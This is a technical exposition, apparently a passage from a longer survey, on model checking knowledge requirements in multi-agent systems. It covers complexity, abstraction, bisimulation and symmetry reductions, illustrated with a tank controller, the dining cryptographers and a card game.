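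Checking what an agent knows can take a lot of computation when the agent has a clock. At time 7, for example, the agent knows φ if φ is true in every state that matches its observation and that the system could be in at that time. The checker must therefore track the set of states the system could be in at each time, and this set can take very long to repeat. If a system starts in one of six separate loops, with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 states, it has only 41 states, but the set of possible states repeats only after 30,030 steps.

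For purely temporal requirements in linear time, most of the difficulty comes from the length of the formula, which is usually short. Huang and van der Meyden show that when requirements also mention knowledge and agents have a clock, the problem can be hard even for a fixed formula as the model grows. This is worse in practice because models are large. They also show that the problem falls in a lower complexity class, P^NP, if the only temporal operators are "at the next step", "at some point" and their opposites, such as AG. Both R1 and R2 belong to this easier fragment.

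Under perfect recall, the checker must track each agent's *information set*, which contains the states the agent considers possible given everything it has observed. After each step, the checker takes the successors of the states in the old set and keeps those that match the new observation. In the tank example, C's information set is {w1} after the reading "ok". Since the tank's condition cannot change, the successors are w1 and w2. Only w2 matches the silent gauge, so the new set is {w2} and C knows that the tank is safe.

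The checker can add these information sets to the states of the model and then label the larger model as before. A model with n states has up to 2^n such sets, but a system may use only a few of them. For example, C can have only five in this version of the tank system.

Nested knowledge takes much more computation to check. To check whether a sender knows that a receiver knows a bit, the checker must record which states the sender considers possible and what the receiver's information set would be in each. The sender's information is then a set of combinations that each contain a set, and every further agent in the chain adds another exponential. Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, illustrate how quickly such numbers grow. Starting from 5, one exponential gives 2^5 = 32, and a second gives 2^32, more than four billion.

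Bozzelli and colleagues determined the exact complexity of the problem, which had been an open question for twenty years. The complexity depends on how often the formula switches from one agent's knowledge to another's. The formula K_C ¬K_C safe contains no switch, because an agent always knows what it knows and does not know, while K_S K_R (bit = 1) contains one. The problem is PSPACE-complete without a switch and needs exponential memory with one, and each further switch adds another exponential. It is therefore *non-elementary*, meaning that no fixed number of exponentials bounds the memory needed for all formulas. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, attributes the same growth in a linear-time logic to the repeated construction of sets of sets.

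These are worst cases, and many useful requirements avoid them. R1 and R2 each mention only one agent's knowledge. Cohen and Lomuscio also found that, for requirements that must hold at every moment and refer only to the present and the past, the checking time depends heavily on the sign of K. If K is positive throughout, the time is polynomial in the number of states, however deeply the knowledge is nested, though it is exponential in the length of the formula. If K is negative throughout, their bound is exponential in the number of states.

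The difference comes from what counts as a violation. To refute "C knows that the tank is safe", the checker needs only one other run that looks the same to C and in which the tank is unsafe. For nested knowledge, it needs a chain of such runs, which it can find without building any information sets. To refute "V does not know that the tank is unsafe", it must show that the tank is unsafe in every run that looks the same to V, so it has to keep track of all of them. Secrecy requirements are therefore hard to check for two reasons. The cautious assumption for them is perfect recall, which makes checking harder, and under perfect recall they are harder to check than requirements that an agent must know something.

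### Why common knowledge can make checking impossible

With perfect recall and common knowledge, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning no program can give the right answer for every finite model and formula. According to Bozzelli and colleagues, van der Meyden and Shilov proved this in 1999. Shilov and Garanina extended the result to branching time, and their proof shows the source of the difficulty.

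The proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with an unlimited tape. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it will eventually halt. Shilov and Garanina construct a system whose runs record the contents of a machine's tape, one cell per step. A run of 50 steps records 50 cells, along with the machine's position and internal state. Other runs record the machine in the middle of a move.

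Two agents each see part of this. Agent 1 cannot distinguish a snapshot from the halfway version that follows it, and agent 2 cannot distinguish that halfway version from the next snapshot. So moving from a snapshot to something agent 1 confuses with it, and then to something agent 2 confuses with that, carries out one step of the computation. This works only because the agents have perfect recall, since an agent that remembered only its current observation would compare only the last cells of two snapshots.

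A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation reachable through a chain of such confusions, however long. A chain can therefore follow the machine's entire computation, so "this is not a halting snapshot" is common knowledge exactly when the machine never halts within the available cells.

For a fixed number of cells there are finitely many snapshots, and a program can check them all. But the run that spells out the starting position can continue with blank cells forever, and AG covers every length. A program that could always check such a formula could also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible. If the formula covers only a fixed number of future steps, the problem is decidable, and Shilov and Garanina show that it is PSPACE-complete.

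Common knowledge can still be checked automatically when agents remember nothing and rely only on their current observation, or on that and a clock. An engineer who needs common knowledge for agents that must act together can therefore limit what the agents remember.

### MCK, MCMAS and the number of states

Of the two main tools, MCK supported all three of these assumptions as of 2013, while MCMAS supported only current observation. MCK therefore suits a secrecy requirement that should hold against an outsider with a log. In MCMAS, the modeller would have to add the log to the outsider's local state, which is possible only if the log has a limited length.

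For MCMAS, the modeller describes an interpreted system agent by agent in the language ISPL and adds the formulas to check, usually in CTLK. MCK's input looks more like an ordinary program.

Both tools can apply the labelling procedure to whole sets of states at once. They encode each state as a row of bits and represent a set of states by a formula true of exactly those rows. An agent cannot distinguish two states if the bits for its local state are the same in both. Each labelling step then becomes an operation on formulas, which the tools store as binary decision diagrams. *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, by Huang and van der Meyden, gives algorithms of this kind for current observation, clocks and both versions of perfect recall.

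A third tool, Verics, can instead look for violations within a limited number of steps. It translates the question into a large formula of ordinary propositional logic and runs a program to search for a solution. If the program finds none, Verics raises the step limit and tries again. Verics can therefore find a short violation without exploring the whole model.

Such methods made it possible to check the dining cryptographers on models with about 10^36 states. A program that labelled states one by one, at a billion per second, would need more than 10^19 years for a model of that size. Lomuscio and Penczek add that tools can handle considerably more cryptographers if the modeller optimises the representation. But decision diagrams can be large, because their size depends heavily on the order of the variables, and finding the best order is itself a hard problem.

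The underlying difficulty is still the number of states. A program with 120 yes-or-no variables can have 2^120 states, or about 10^36, so labelling can take time exponential in the length of the program. Lomuscio and Penczek call this the state explosion problem. It arises even under current observation, before the checker builds any information sets.

Merging states directly reduces their number. Suppose a plant has ten tanks, each with a gauge that shows one of 1,000 pressures. The readings alone have 10^30 possible combinations. If the requirements depend only on whether each pressure is low, normal or high, an engineer can merge all the readings within each range, which leaves 3^10 = 59,049 combinations.

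## Which knowledge requirements survive when states are merged?

Sorting the gauge readings of ten tanks into low, normal and high gives the engineer a model small enough to check. The check is useful only if every formula that is true in the smaller model is also true in the original. Researchers call the original the *concrete model*, the smaller one the *abstract model*, and this guarantee *preservation*. Cohen and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds, however the engineer merges the states, for requirements that are only about what agents must know, never about what they must not know. Their method extends *existential abstraction*, which Clarke, Grumberg and Long published in 1994 for requirements about time alone.

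### Merging one agent at a time

The engineer does not merge global states directly, but sorts each agent's local states into classes and does the same with its actions. The classes can be as coarse or as fine as the engineer likes, and choosing them well is a problem of its own. Once they are fixed, the rest of the abstract model follows mechanically:

1. Each class of an agent's local states becomes one local state in the abstract model, and each class of its actions becomes one action.
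2. If the agent may perform an action in some local state, then in the abstract model it may perform the action's class in that state's class.
3. If a joint action can take an agent from local state l to local state l′, then the classes of the actions involved can take it from the class of l to the class of l′.
4. A global state of the abstract model consists of one class per agent, with the environment counting as an agent. It is an initial state if some concrete initial state falls into those classes.
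5. A basic fact stays only if it never differs between two global states that fall into the same classes. All other basic facts drop out, and formulas can no longer mention them.

The method is called existential because the abstract model has a step from one class to another whenever at least one member of the first has a step to a member of the second. An agent in the abstract model can therefore do anything it could do in at least one local state of its current class, which may be more than it could do in any single state. The abstract model is thus an *over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything the concrete model allows and possibly more.

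Applying the method to the tank requires specifying the tank's rules. Suppose the environment has four actions, a1 to a4, one for each of the reachable states w1 to w4, and can choose any of them at any time. Each action sets the tank's condition, C's reading and V's bit to their values in the corresponding state. For example, a3 makes the tank unsafe, the gauge silent and the bit 0.

An engineer who wants to check R1, AG(reading ok → K_C safe), might merge C's readings none and alarm into one class, "not ok", and leave everything else alone, including the actions. The four states then look like this:

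| Concrete state | Tank | C's class | V's bit | K_C safe in the abstract model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | safe | ok | 0 | true |
| w2 | safe | not ok | 0 | false |
| w3 | unsafe | not ok | 0 | false |
| w4 | unsafe | not ok | 1 | false |

The facts "safe" and "reading ok" stay in the model. "Reading alarm" drops out because it is true of one reading in the class "not ok" and false of the other. R1 uses only the two facts that stay. The reading is ok in only one abstract state, and the tank is safe there, so R1 is true. C no longer knows in w4 that the tank is unsafe, because it cannot tell w4 from w2, but R1 does not depend on that knowledge.

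The saving is tiny here. There are still four reachable global states, because V's bit distinguishes w3 from w4. R1 does not mention V, so the engineer could also merge the bit's two values, which would leave three states.

The abstract model is itself an interpreted system, so an ordinary model checker can take it as input. According to Cohen and colleagues, earlier methods, including those in Enea and Dima's *Abstractions of multi-agent systems* (2007), treat a model as a bare graph with a separate relation for each agent's knowledge, approximate each relation, and do not produce a smaller system that a tool could read. In the 2009 method, an agent's classes already determine what it cannot distinguish, so abstracting for requirements about knowledge takes no more work than abstracting for requirements about time. Francesco Russo, one of the four authors, automated the method in his 2011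 doctoral thesis. He wrote two programs that read a system description for the model checker MCMAS and produce a smaller one. One program merges the values of a variable, as in the example of the ten tanks, and the other replaces groups of variables with single new ones.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof rests on the idea of a *simulation*, a relation between the states of the concrete model and those of the abstract model that meets four conditions:

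1. Every concrete initial state is related to some abstract initial state.

Whenever a concrete state g is related to an abstract state g′:

2. g and g′ agree on every basic fact that the abstract model keeps.
3. If the concrete system can move from g to a state s, the abstract system can move from g′ to some state related to s.
4. If agent i cannot distinguish g from a state s, it cannot distinguish g′ from some state related to s.

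Conditions 1 to 3 come from the work on time, and Cohen and colleagues added condition 4 for knowledge. Merging always produces a simulation, which relates each concrete state g to the abstract state it falls into, written [g]. Condition 1 follows from the fourth step of the construction, and condition 2 from the fifth. Condition 3 holds because every concrete step results from some joint action that the agents' rules allow, and the second and third steps of the construction carry that action and its effects over to the classes. The proof of condition 4 is part of the argument about K_i below.

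The logic in question is ACTLK. Its formulas consist of basic facts, negated basic facts, "and", "or", K_i and operators such as AG and AF that speak of all paths. The theorem is:

> If an ACTLK formula uses only basic facts that the abstract model keeps and is true in the abstract model, it is also true in the concrete model.

The proof works up from the smallest formulas to larger ones, showing at each stage that if a formula is true in [g], it is true in g. For basic facts and their negations, this is condition 2. For formulas built with "and" or "or", it is immediate. For formulas about all paths, condition 3 ensures that every concrete path has a matching abstract path, so whatever is true on all the abstract paths is true on all the concrete ones. Koleini, Ritter and Ryan (2014) write out each case in *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies*.

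For knowledge, suppose K_i φ is true in [g] and the result is already proved for φ. Let s be any reachable concrete state that agent i cannot distinguish from g.

- Agent i has the same local state in s and in g. Equal local states belong to the same class, so i also has the same local state in [s] and in [g].
- The concrete system can reach s from an initial state. By conditions 1 and 3, the abstract system can reach [s] from an initial state.
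- Therefore [s] is a reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from [g], which proves condition 4. Since K_i φ is true in [g], φ is true in [s].
- By the result for φ, φ is true in s.

Since s was an arbitrary state that i cannot distinguish from g, φ is true in every such state, so K_i φ is true in g.

The argument works because merging can only add to the possibilities an agent has to consider. It can put more local states into the agent's current class, and it can make more global states reachable. If an agent knows φ despite the added possibilities, it also knows φ without them.

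A similar idea appears in work on how information changes. *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance* (van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to describe all the ways a group of agents can become less informed. It also describes the extreme case, a model in which every combination of basic facts is possible and no agent can tell any of these combinations apart. This model simulates every other, but its agents know only the basic facts that could not be otherwise, so checking it would give no useful information about a controller and a tank.

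The theorem also explains why it is cautious to assume that an agent has only its current observation when a requirement says the agent must know something. Merging all the histories that end in the same observation turns an agent with a log into one that has only its current observation.

### What the guarantee covers

R1 is an ACTLK formula because its only negation, which is implicit in the arrow, applies to the basic fact "reading ok". Most requirements in which K is positive are also ACTLK formulas, including those that an agent act only on what it knows, come to know something, or know that another agent knows it. If any of these requirements holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the original, as long as the merging preserves the basic facts it mentions.

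ACTLK has no operator for common knowledge, but the proof extends to it, because the abstract model contains a match for every chain of states in which some member of the group cannot tell each state from the next. Distributed knowledge also carries over. If each member's local state is the same in two states, the two fall into the same class for every member, so merging cannot help the members tell them apart by pooling what they know.

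The guarantee does not extend to R2, AG ¬K_V unsafe, because an added possibility can stop an agent from knowing in the abstract model something it knows in the concrete one. "Close the valve whenever you know that the tank is unsafe" also falls outside ACTLK, because K occurs negatively in it. Koleini and colleagues ran into this limit with software for reviewing conference papers. An author can see how many papers each reviewer has and a list of those papers that leaves out her own. If the list is one paper shorter than the count, she knows that the reviewer has her paper. The requirement that she never find this out is not an ACTLK formula, so they needed a separate, interactive procedure for it.

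ACTLK also leaves out requirements that something be possible, such as "there is always some path on which the controller comes to know that the tank is safe". An abstract model may contain such a path when the concrete system has none.

Some methods for shrinking a model come with no guarantee about knowledge. Jamroga and Kim (2022), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, remove variables from a model's description and prove preservation for a logic of time that has no knowledge operator K_i. In their main example, a voter may prove to a coercer how she voted. They represent the coercer's knowledge by a variable that becomes 1 when the coercer receives the proof. The theorem covers this variable because it is a basic fact like any other, but it records only what the coercer has received, not everything the coercer can work out. If there were only one candidate,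 the coercer would know how she voted without any proof, and the variable would still be 0. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) presents a tool that also removes variables, and lists requirements about time and knowledge as future work.

The theorem works in only one direction. If a formula is false in the abstract model, the concrete system may violate it, or merging may have removed information the agent needs.

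### Two ways to lose R1

Suppose the engineer merges C's readings ok and none, and keeps alarm separate. The fact "reading ok" then differs between states in the same class, so the simplified model omits it and R1 cannot be stated. The nearest requirement we can state is that whenever there is no alarm, C knows the tank is safe. This is false because w1, w2 and w3 are all in C's class "no alarm", and the tank is unsafe in w3.

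The fact "reading ok" would survive if the environment kept its own record of the gauge's signal. The engineer could then state R1, but it would be false in the abstract model, because C could not tell w1 from w3. The engineer could still prove R1 for the concrete model by using Moses's principle of knowledge of preconditions. In the concrete model, C's local state determines whether the reading is ok, so R1 is equivalent to AG(reading ok → safe), which does not mention knowledge. That formula is true in the abstract model, since the environment's record links the signal to the tank's condition. By the theorem, the formula is also true in the concrete model, so R1 is true there even though it is false in the abstract model.

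Merging actions can lose R1 even if C's classes are fine enough. With the classes "ok" and "not ok", for example, the engineer might also merge action a1, which makes the tank safe and the reading ok, with a3, which makes the tank unsafe and the gauge silent. The merged action can make the tank safe or unsafe, and C's reading ok or not ok. Because the construction merges each agent's rule separately, these outcomes can vary independently. The abstract system can therefore reach a state in which the tank is unsafe and the reading is ok, although no concrete action leads there. When the reading is ok, C then no longer knows that the tank is safe, so R1 fails.

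Some actions, such as a3 and a4, can be merged without harm. Under either one, the tank becomes unsafe and C's reading becomes "not ok"; only V's bit differs. With both actions in one class, the abstract system reaches the same four states as before.

### Two values stand in for all of them

The bit-transmission problem concerns a single bit, but real senders transmit more. Cohen and colleagues let the sender S send the receiver R a value from any set, and show that checking the protocol for two values is enough for a set of any size.

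S's local state consists of its value and whether it has received an acknowledgement. R's local state is either empty or the value it has received. Otherwise the protocol is unchanged. The requirement, for every possible value d, is

> AG(value = d ∧ acknowledged → K_S K_R (value = d))

where "acknowledged" means that S has received the acknowledgement.

For each value there are three reachable states: R has nothing, R has the value but S has no acknowledgement, and S has the acknowledgement. With 64-bit values, that makes about 5.5·10^19 states. To shrink the model, we can keep one value, say 17, and merge all the others into a single class, "not 17", along with the actions that send and acknowledge them. The merged model has six reachable states and is exactly the protocol for a single bit, with 17 and "not 17" in place of 1 and 0.

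One can check the requirement for d = 17 by hand in this small model. If S has the value 17 and an acknowledgement, R must have received 17. Whenever R has 17, S's value is 17, so R knows the value. R knows it in every state that S considers possible, so S knows that R knows it. By the theorem, the requirement for d = 17 is also true in the full protocol. Any other value gives the same small model with different names, so this one check covers every value, even if there are infinitely many.

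Going further and merging all the values into one would make the requirement impossible to state. The fact "value = 17" would be true of some members of the single class and false of others, so it would drop out. The only basic fact left in Cohen and colleagues' model would be that S has an acknowledgement. They point out that researchers often merge all the values when checking the protocol against requirements about time, which usually concern only the order of messages and not their content.

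How far states can be merged therefore depends on what the agents must know. If S only needed to know that R had received something, a single class for all values would be enough, provided the model had a basic fact for "R has received a value". That fact doesn't depend on the value, and in the merged model it is true whenever S has an acknowledgement. For S to know that R knows the value is 17, the model must keep 17 separate from the other values.

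### A card game whose players forget

The other example in the paper shows how much merging states can shrink a model, and how easily a requirement can fail to survive the merging. Two players, A and B, get nine cards each from a deck of ten red and ten black cards, numbered 1 to 10 in each colour. Each round, both play a card. Red beats black, and between two cards of the same colour the higher number wins. Whoever wins more of the nine rounds wins the game. Each player sees their own hand and remembers every card played, and a third agent keeps the score.

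There are 9,237,800 ways to deal the cards, and the game has about 3·10^18 reachable states, mainly because so many histories are possible. Cohen and colleagues consider this too many even for a model checker that uses binary decision diagrams. Such checkers had handled models of the dining cryptographers protocol with far more states, but decision diagrams compress some models much better than others.

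The abstract game leaves out the numbers on the cards and the players' memories. A player's local state is the number of red cards and the number of black cards they hold. When two cards of the same colour meet, either player can win, because the outcome depends on the missing numbers. The score keeper's local states are the same as in the original game.

The requirement is that a player with only red cards knows from the start that they will win, and also knows that the opponent knows it:

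> onlyred_B → K_B (AF win_B ∧ K_A AF win_B)

Here onlyred_B means that B holds only red cards, and win_B that the game is over and B has won.

The colours alone are enough to prove it. If B has nine red cards, only one red card is left, so A has at most one. B loses at most the round in which A plays that card, and therefore wins at least eight. That settles what B knows about the result. For the nested part, consider what A can see:

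- If A has nine black cards, B has at most one black card and so at least eight red ones. Each red card wins its round, so B wins at least eight.
- If A has eight black cards and one red, B has at most two black cards. A can win at most three rounds, one with the red card and two with black cards against B's black cards. B wins at least six.

A therefore knows in either case that B will win. B cannot tell which of the two hands A has, but knows it is one of them, so B knows that A knows B will win. By the theorem, all of this is also true in the full game with its numbered cards and long memories.

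The paper puts the size of the abstract game at about 5 million reachable states, with 36 possible initial states. Its own definitions allow far fewer. At the start each player has nine cards and the deck has ten of each colour. The two players together must then have eight, nine or ten red cards, and there are 9, 10 and 9 ways to divide these between them. That makes 28 initial states. After k rounds, each player has 9 − k cards, of which anything from none to all may be red, so there are 10 − k possible hands for each player. There are k + 1 possible scores. The number of reachable states is therefore at most

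> 10²·1 + 9²·2 + 8²·3 + … + 1²·10 = 1,210

Some of these combinations would need more red or black cards than the deck contains. Without them, 970 remain. The error does not affect the theorem or the example, but it understates the benefit of merging. The paper reports that merging reduces the number of states by a factor of 5·10^11, but the correct factor is about 3·10^15.

A reviewer of the paper suggested a second requirement, that a player with only red cards eventually knows that they have won:

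> onlyred_B → AF K_B win_B

This is true in the full game, because B remembers every round and can work out the score once the last card has been played. It is false in the abstract game, where B's local state at the end is an empty hand whether B has won or lost. B cannot know any earlier that the game is won either, because win_B becomes true only when the game is over. So in the abstract game, B knows at the start that they will win but does not know at the end that they have won.

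The two requirements differ in when B needs the information. To predict the win, B needs only the hand of nine red cards, which the abstract game keeps. To know about the win afterwards, B has to remember something about the hand or the rounds, and the engineer merged all such memories into one. B could know this without the whole log if B's classes also recorded one bit, whether all the cards B was dealt were red. B would then know at the end of the abstract game that a player with such a hand must have won, and the theorem would carry the result over to the full game.

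## Why can a simplified model hide what an agent knows, and what prevents it?

R2, the secrecy requirement that V never knows that the tank is unsafe, is false in the tank system because V knows it in w4. Suppose an engineer simplifies the model before checking R2 by merging V's two bit values into one class. V then has the same local state everywhere and cannot tell w4 from w1, where the tank is safe. V therefore never knows that the tank is unsafe in the simplified model, and the model checker wrongly reports that the system satisfies R2.

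The engineer gets no warning, because the fact "unsafe" describes the environment and survives the merging, so the engineer can still state R2. The abstract model also works for checking R1, which does not mention V. But the ACTLK theorem covers only requirements about what agents must know. Once all of V's local states are merged, V knows only the facts that hold in every reachable state, so any fact that is false in at least one of them will appear to be hidden from V.

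The same error can affect requirements unrelated to secrecy. Merging C's readings none and alarm does no harm to R1, but it can give the wrong result for "close the valve whenever you know that the tank is unsafe", AG(K_C unsafe → close). A controller that leaves the valve open in w4 violates this requirement in the concrete model. In the abstract model, C never knows that the tank is unsafe, so the requirement holds trivially, whatever the controller does.

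In the conference software that Koleini and colleagues studied, an author works out who her reviewer is by comparing the number of papers he has with the number she can see. A model that merged all the values of either number would hide this leak. Koleini and colleagues also criticise RW and PoliVer, two earlier tools for checking access policies, for missing anything an agent works out by reasoning, because those tools treat knowledge as only what the agent can read or has itself changed.

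### Keeping the agent's local states apart is not enough

V can lose its knowledge even if the engineer keeps its two bit values separate. Suppose the engineer merges the environment's actions a2 and a4, which lead to w2 and w4. As with a1 and a3, the outcomes can then vary independently, and one of the new combinations is a safe tank with bit 1. V can no longer conclude from a 1 that the tank is unsafe, and R2 is again true in the abstract model.

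The merging has in effect given the gauge false alarms, which the real gauge does not have.

A single extra state of that kind removes V's knowledge, whether the state comes from merging V's local states or from adding transitions. Logics that compare several runs have the same problem. If a requirement calls for a second, similar-looking run, an over-approximation may meet it with a run that the real system cannot produce.

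### Deleting behaviour creates knowledge

Engineers also simplify models by leaving out events that seem unimportant. Suppose an engineer deletes action a3 because an unsafe tank with a silent gauge is rare. The reachable states are then w1, w2 and w4. In w2, where the gauge is silent, C now knows the tank is safe, because w3 was the only state that left C in doubt. A controller that opens the valve whenever there is no alarm satisfies AG(open → K_C safe) in this model. In the real system, the same controller would sometimes open the valve on an unsafe tank.

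The table shows both effects for a basic fact φ and a state that the simplified model shares with the full one.

| The simplified model has | If K_i φ is true in it | If ¬K_i φ is true in it |
|---|---|---|
| more possibilities | the agent knows φ in the full model | the agent may still know φ in the full model |
| fewer possibilities | the agent may not know φ in the full model | the agent does not know φ in the full model |

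The table covers a single state, but R2 begins with AG and so applies to all reachable states. Neither kind of model can therefore prove it. A model with fewer possibilities may lack the state in which V learns the secret. If the engineer deletes a4, for example, V always has the bit 0 and R2 is true in the model, although the real system can reach w4. A model with more possibilities contains all the real states but may understate what V knows in them. A violation of R2 in such a model is not conclusive either, because V may know the secret only in a state that the real system never reaches.

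If a model with fewer possibilities violates a requirement like R1, the full model does too. If C has the reading ok in one state and cannot distinguish that state from another in which the tank is unsafe, both states also exist in the full model, so R1 is false there too. A tool such as Verics can therefore find real violations by searching only part of a model.

To prove R2, an engineer needs a simplified model that either is accurate in both directions or records separately which possibilities an agent certainly has and which it only might have.

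### Matching in both directions

The ACTLK theorem relies on a simulation, in which the abstract model matches everything in the concrete one. A *bisimulation* is a relation in which the matching holds in both directions. In the version that Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden use, the engineer first chooses the agents and basic facts that matter. A relation between the states of two models is a bisimulation if, whenever g is related to g′, three conditions hold for those agents and facts:

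- **Atoms:** g and g′ agree on every basic fact.
- **Forth:** if agent i cannot distinguish g from a state s, it cannot distinguish g′ from some state related to s.
- **Back:** if agent i cannot distinguish g′ from a state s′, it cannot distinguish g from some state related to s′.

Related states then satisfy the same formulas about the chosen agents' knowledge of the chosen facts, however deeply the knowledge is nested and whether K occurs positively or negatively. If the requirements also involve time, "forth" and "back" must hold for the system's steps too, and each initial state of either model must be related to an initial state of the other.

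Plain merging always satisfies "forth" but can break "back". After the engineer merges V's bit values, V cannot distinguish the abstract state [w4] from [w1]. "Back" would then require a concrete state in [w1] that V cannot distinguish from w4, but the only such state is w4 itself, which is not in [w1]. "Back" also fails when the engineer merges the actions a2 and a4, because no reachable concrete state corresponds to a safe tank with the bit 1.

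The proof for K_i in the ACTLK theorem used "forth" to show that the smaller model cannot create knowledge. With the two models exchanged, the same proof uses "back" to show that the smaller model cannot hide knowledge. Every state that agent i cannot distinguish from g′ has a partner that i cannot distinguish from g, so whatever i knows in g it also knows in g′.

Some mergings satisfy both conditions, and a program can find them by *partition refinement*. Suppose only V and the tank's condition matter. The program first groups states with the same basic facts, which gives {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}. It then splits any group whose states differ in which groups V considers possible. V considers a safe tank possible in w3 but not in w4, so the program separates them. V considers the same groups possible in w1 and w2, so they stay together. Every state can lead to every other, so the system's steps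 cause no further splits. The resulting model has three states, and R2 is correctly false in it.

If C's knowledge matters too, the program must also separate w1 from w2, because w1 is the only state where C knows that the tank is safe. The reduced model then has four states, so it is no smaller than the original. An exact reduction can merge states only if the differences between them don't matter to any of the chosen agents.

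Merging all bisimilar states produces the *bisimulation contraction*, the smallest model that agrees with the original on every formula. Bolander and Burigana (2024), in *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions*, show how to shrink a model further if only formulas up to a certain nesting depth matter. A formula of depth 2, for example, can describe what one agent knows about another's knowledge, but nothing deeper. Their contraction has the fewest states possible for a given depth, and it can be exponentially smaller than the one researchers used before. A state far from the starting point has to match its replacement only to the depth that remains when evaluation of a formula reaches it.

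This method was developed for *epistemic planning*, where a program searches for a series of actions that will give agents specified knowledge. According to *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024), planners usually contract each epistemic state as soon as they compute it. The depth limit is less helpful for R2, because AG covers any number of future steps.

Partition refinement also starts from the full model, which the engineer may be unable to build. The reductions below work from the description of the system instead.

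### Replacing the coins with a trusted third party

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden proved a bisimulation by hand for a family of protocols based on the dining cryptographers. In the general form of this protocol, each diner has a message bit, which is 1 if they want to send a signal. Each diner announces the *exclusive or* of this bit and the coins they can see, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Every coin affects two announcements, so the coins cancel out when the diners take the exclusive or of all the announcements. The result shows only whether an odd number of diners have a message bit of 1.

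In the abstract protocol, which has no coins, each diner privately sends their message bit to a trusted third party, who computes the exclusive or of the bits and announces it.

The diners in the original protocol hear every individual announcement but learn nothing extra from this, which is the "back" part of the proof. Suppose there are three diners, and diner 2 sends a 1 and diner 3 a 0. Diner 1 cannot see the coin between the other two. If that coin had landed the other way up and diner 3 had sent the 1 instead, diners 2 and 3 would still have made the same announcements. So diner 1 cannot tell which of them sent the 1, just as with the trusted third party.

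As stated, the lemma behind this step allows any arrangement of shared coins, but it also needs the condition that when any one diner is left out, the others are still linked to each other through coins they share. The arrangement around a table meets this condition. If instead the only coins were ones that diner 1 shared with each of the others, diner 1 would see every coin and could work out everyone's message. Replacing the coins with a trusted third party that reveals only the combined result would then hide knowledge that diner 1 really has.

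A longer program may use the protocol many times, with other actions in between. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden prove that replacing every use with the trusted third party does not change the answer for any formula about the diners' knowledge, provided the formula does not mention the coins or the individual announcements. The diners have perfect recall. The logic has no operators for time, so an engineer checks each formula at a chosen point in the program.

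They applied this to a system for anonymous broadcasting. With n agents, agents can reserve slots in the first n rounds and send one-bit messages in those slots in the next n. The system cannot satisfy the requirement that no agent ever knows another's message, because if everyone successfully sends a 1, everyone knows that the others did. They therefore checked that an agent either knows that all the others have the same message or does not know the message of any particular agent. This requirement contains K both positively and negatively, so plain merging would give no guarantee. The table shows how long the model checker MCK took to check it.

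| Agents | Rounds | With coins | With a trusted third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7,350 seconds | 17.8 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | out of memory | 249 seconds |
| 5 | 10 | out of memory | 1,990 seconds |

With five agents, MCK ran out of memory on the original protocol after a single round.

The faster checks made it possible to study how agents learn about collisions. An agent reserves a slot by sending a 1 in that slot's round. If two agents pick the same slot, their bits cancel and the result is 0, but three agents produce a 1, as a single agent does. Suppose agents 1 to 4 pick slots 4, 3, 1 and 3. The results for the four slots are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Agent 2 picked slot 3 and sees a 0 there, so at least one other agent must have picked it too. The 1s in slots 1 and 4 each require at least one agent, which accounts for the other two. Agent 2 therefore knows that slots 1 and 4 are free of collisions.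 Agent 1 does not know this about slot 1, because for all it can tell, the other three agents all picked that slot.

The abstract protocol preserves such differences between agents exactly. It also makes them easier to find, because it contains no coins to consider when identifying the conditions under which an agent knows about a collision.

### Keeping one state for each symmetrical group

Deleting states can be exact too, if the model checker compensates for the missing ones. Many protocols treat all their agents alike, so their models contain groups of initial states that differ only in which agent is which. In the muddy children puzzle, each of n children may have mud on their forehead and sees only the others' foreheads. The puzzle has 2^n initial states, but these form only n + 1 groups, one for each possible number of muddy children. Cohen, Dam and colleagues, in *A symmetry reduction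 technique for model checking temporal-epistemic logic*, keep one initial state from each group.

If the engineer only deleted states, agents in the simplified model would know things they don't know in the original. Suppose the engineer keeps the state in which only child 2 is muddy to represent all the states with one muddy child, and deletes the others. If no child is muddy, child 1 sees no mud. The only other state in which she would see no mud is the one where she alone is muddy, and the engineer has deleted it. So in the simplified model child 1 would know that she is clean, although she can't actually tell.

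Cohen and colleagues prevent this by changing the truth clause for K_i. The checker considers each remaining state and every state it can obtain from one by exchanging the agents' names. If it exchanges children 1 and 2 in the state where only child 2 is muddy, it gets the missing state where only child 1 is muddy. Child 1 cannot distinguish this state from the one where nobody is muddy. The checker also exchanges the names in the formula, so it determines whether child 1 is muddy in the missing state by checking whether child 2 is muddy in the remaining one. Child 2 is muddy there, so when nobody is muddy, child 1 does not know that she is clean.

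A CTLK formula is true in the reduced model under this clause exactly when it is true in the full model under the normal clause. This requires that the exchanges of names change neither the system's behaviour nor the formula's meaning. A requirement that applies to all agents alike, such as "no diner ever knows that a particular other diner paid", always meets the condition on formulas.

The dining cryptographers have less symmetry than the muddy children, because each diner shares coins only with neighbours. Cohen and colleagues therefore use only exchanges that move everyone the same number of seats around the table. For 14 diners this reduced the model from 737,280 states to 98,304. A version of MCMAS with the new clause checked the anonymity requirement in 9 seconds instead of 302.

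### Ignoring the order of independent actions

A model can also be large because it contains the same events in many orders. If two agents act independently, the order of their actions often makes no difference, but the full model includes both orders and all the states in between. *Partial order reduction* explores only some of the orders.

Lomuscio, Penczek and Qu, in *Towards Partial Order Reduction for Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, worked out the theory for a linear-time logic of knowledge. The same three authors turned the idea into an algorithm in *Partial order reductions for model checking temporal-epistemic logics over interleaved multi-agent systems* (2010). It applies to systems in which only one action happens at a time, though several agents may take part in it. In each state, the algorithm can explore a selection of the possible actions and postpone the rest. For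 the linear-time logic, the selection must meet four conditions:

1. No action outside the selection that shares an agent with a selected action can happen before one of the selected actions does.
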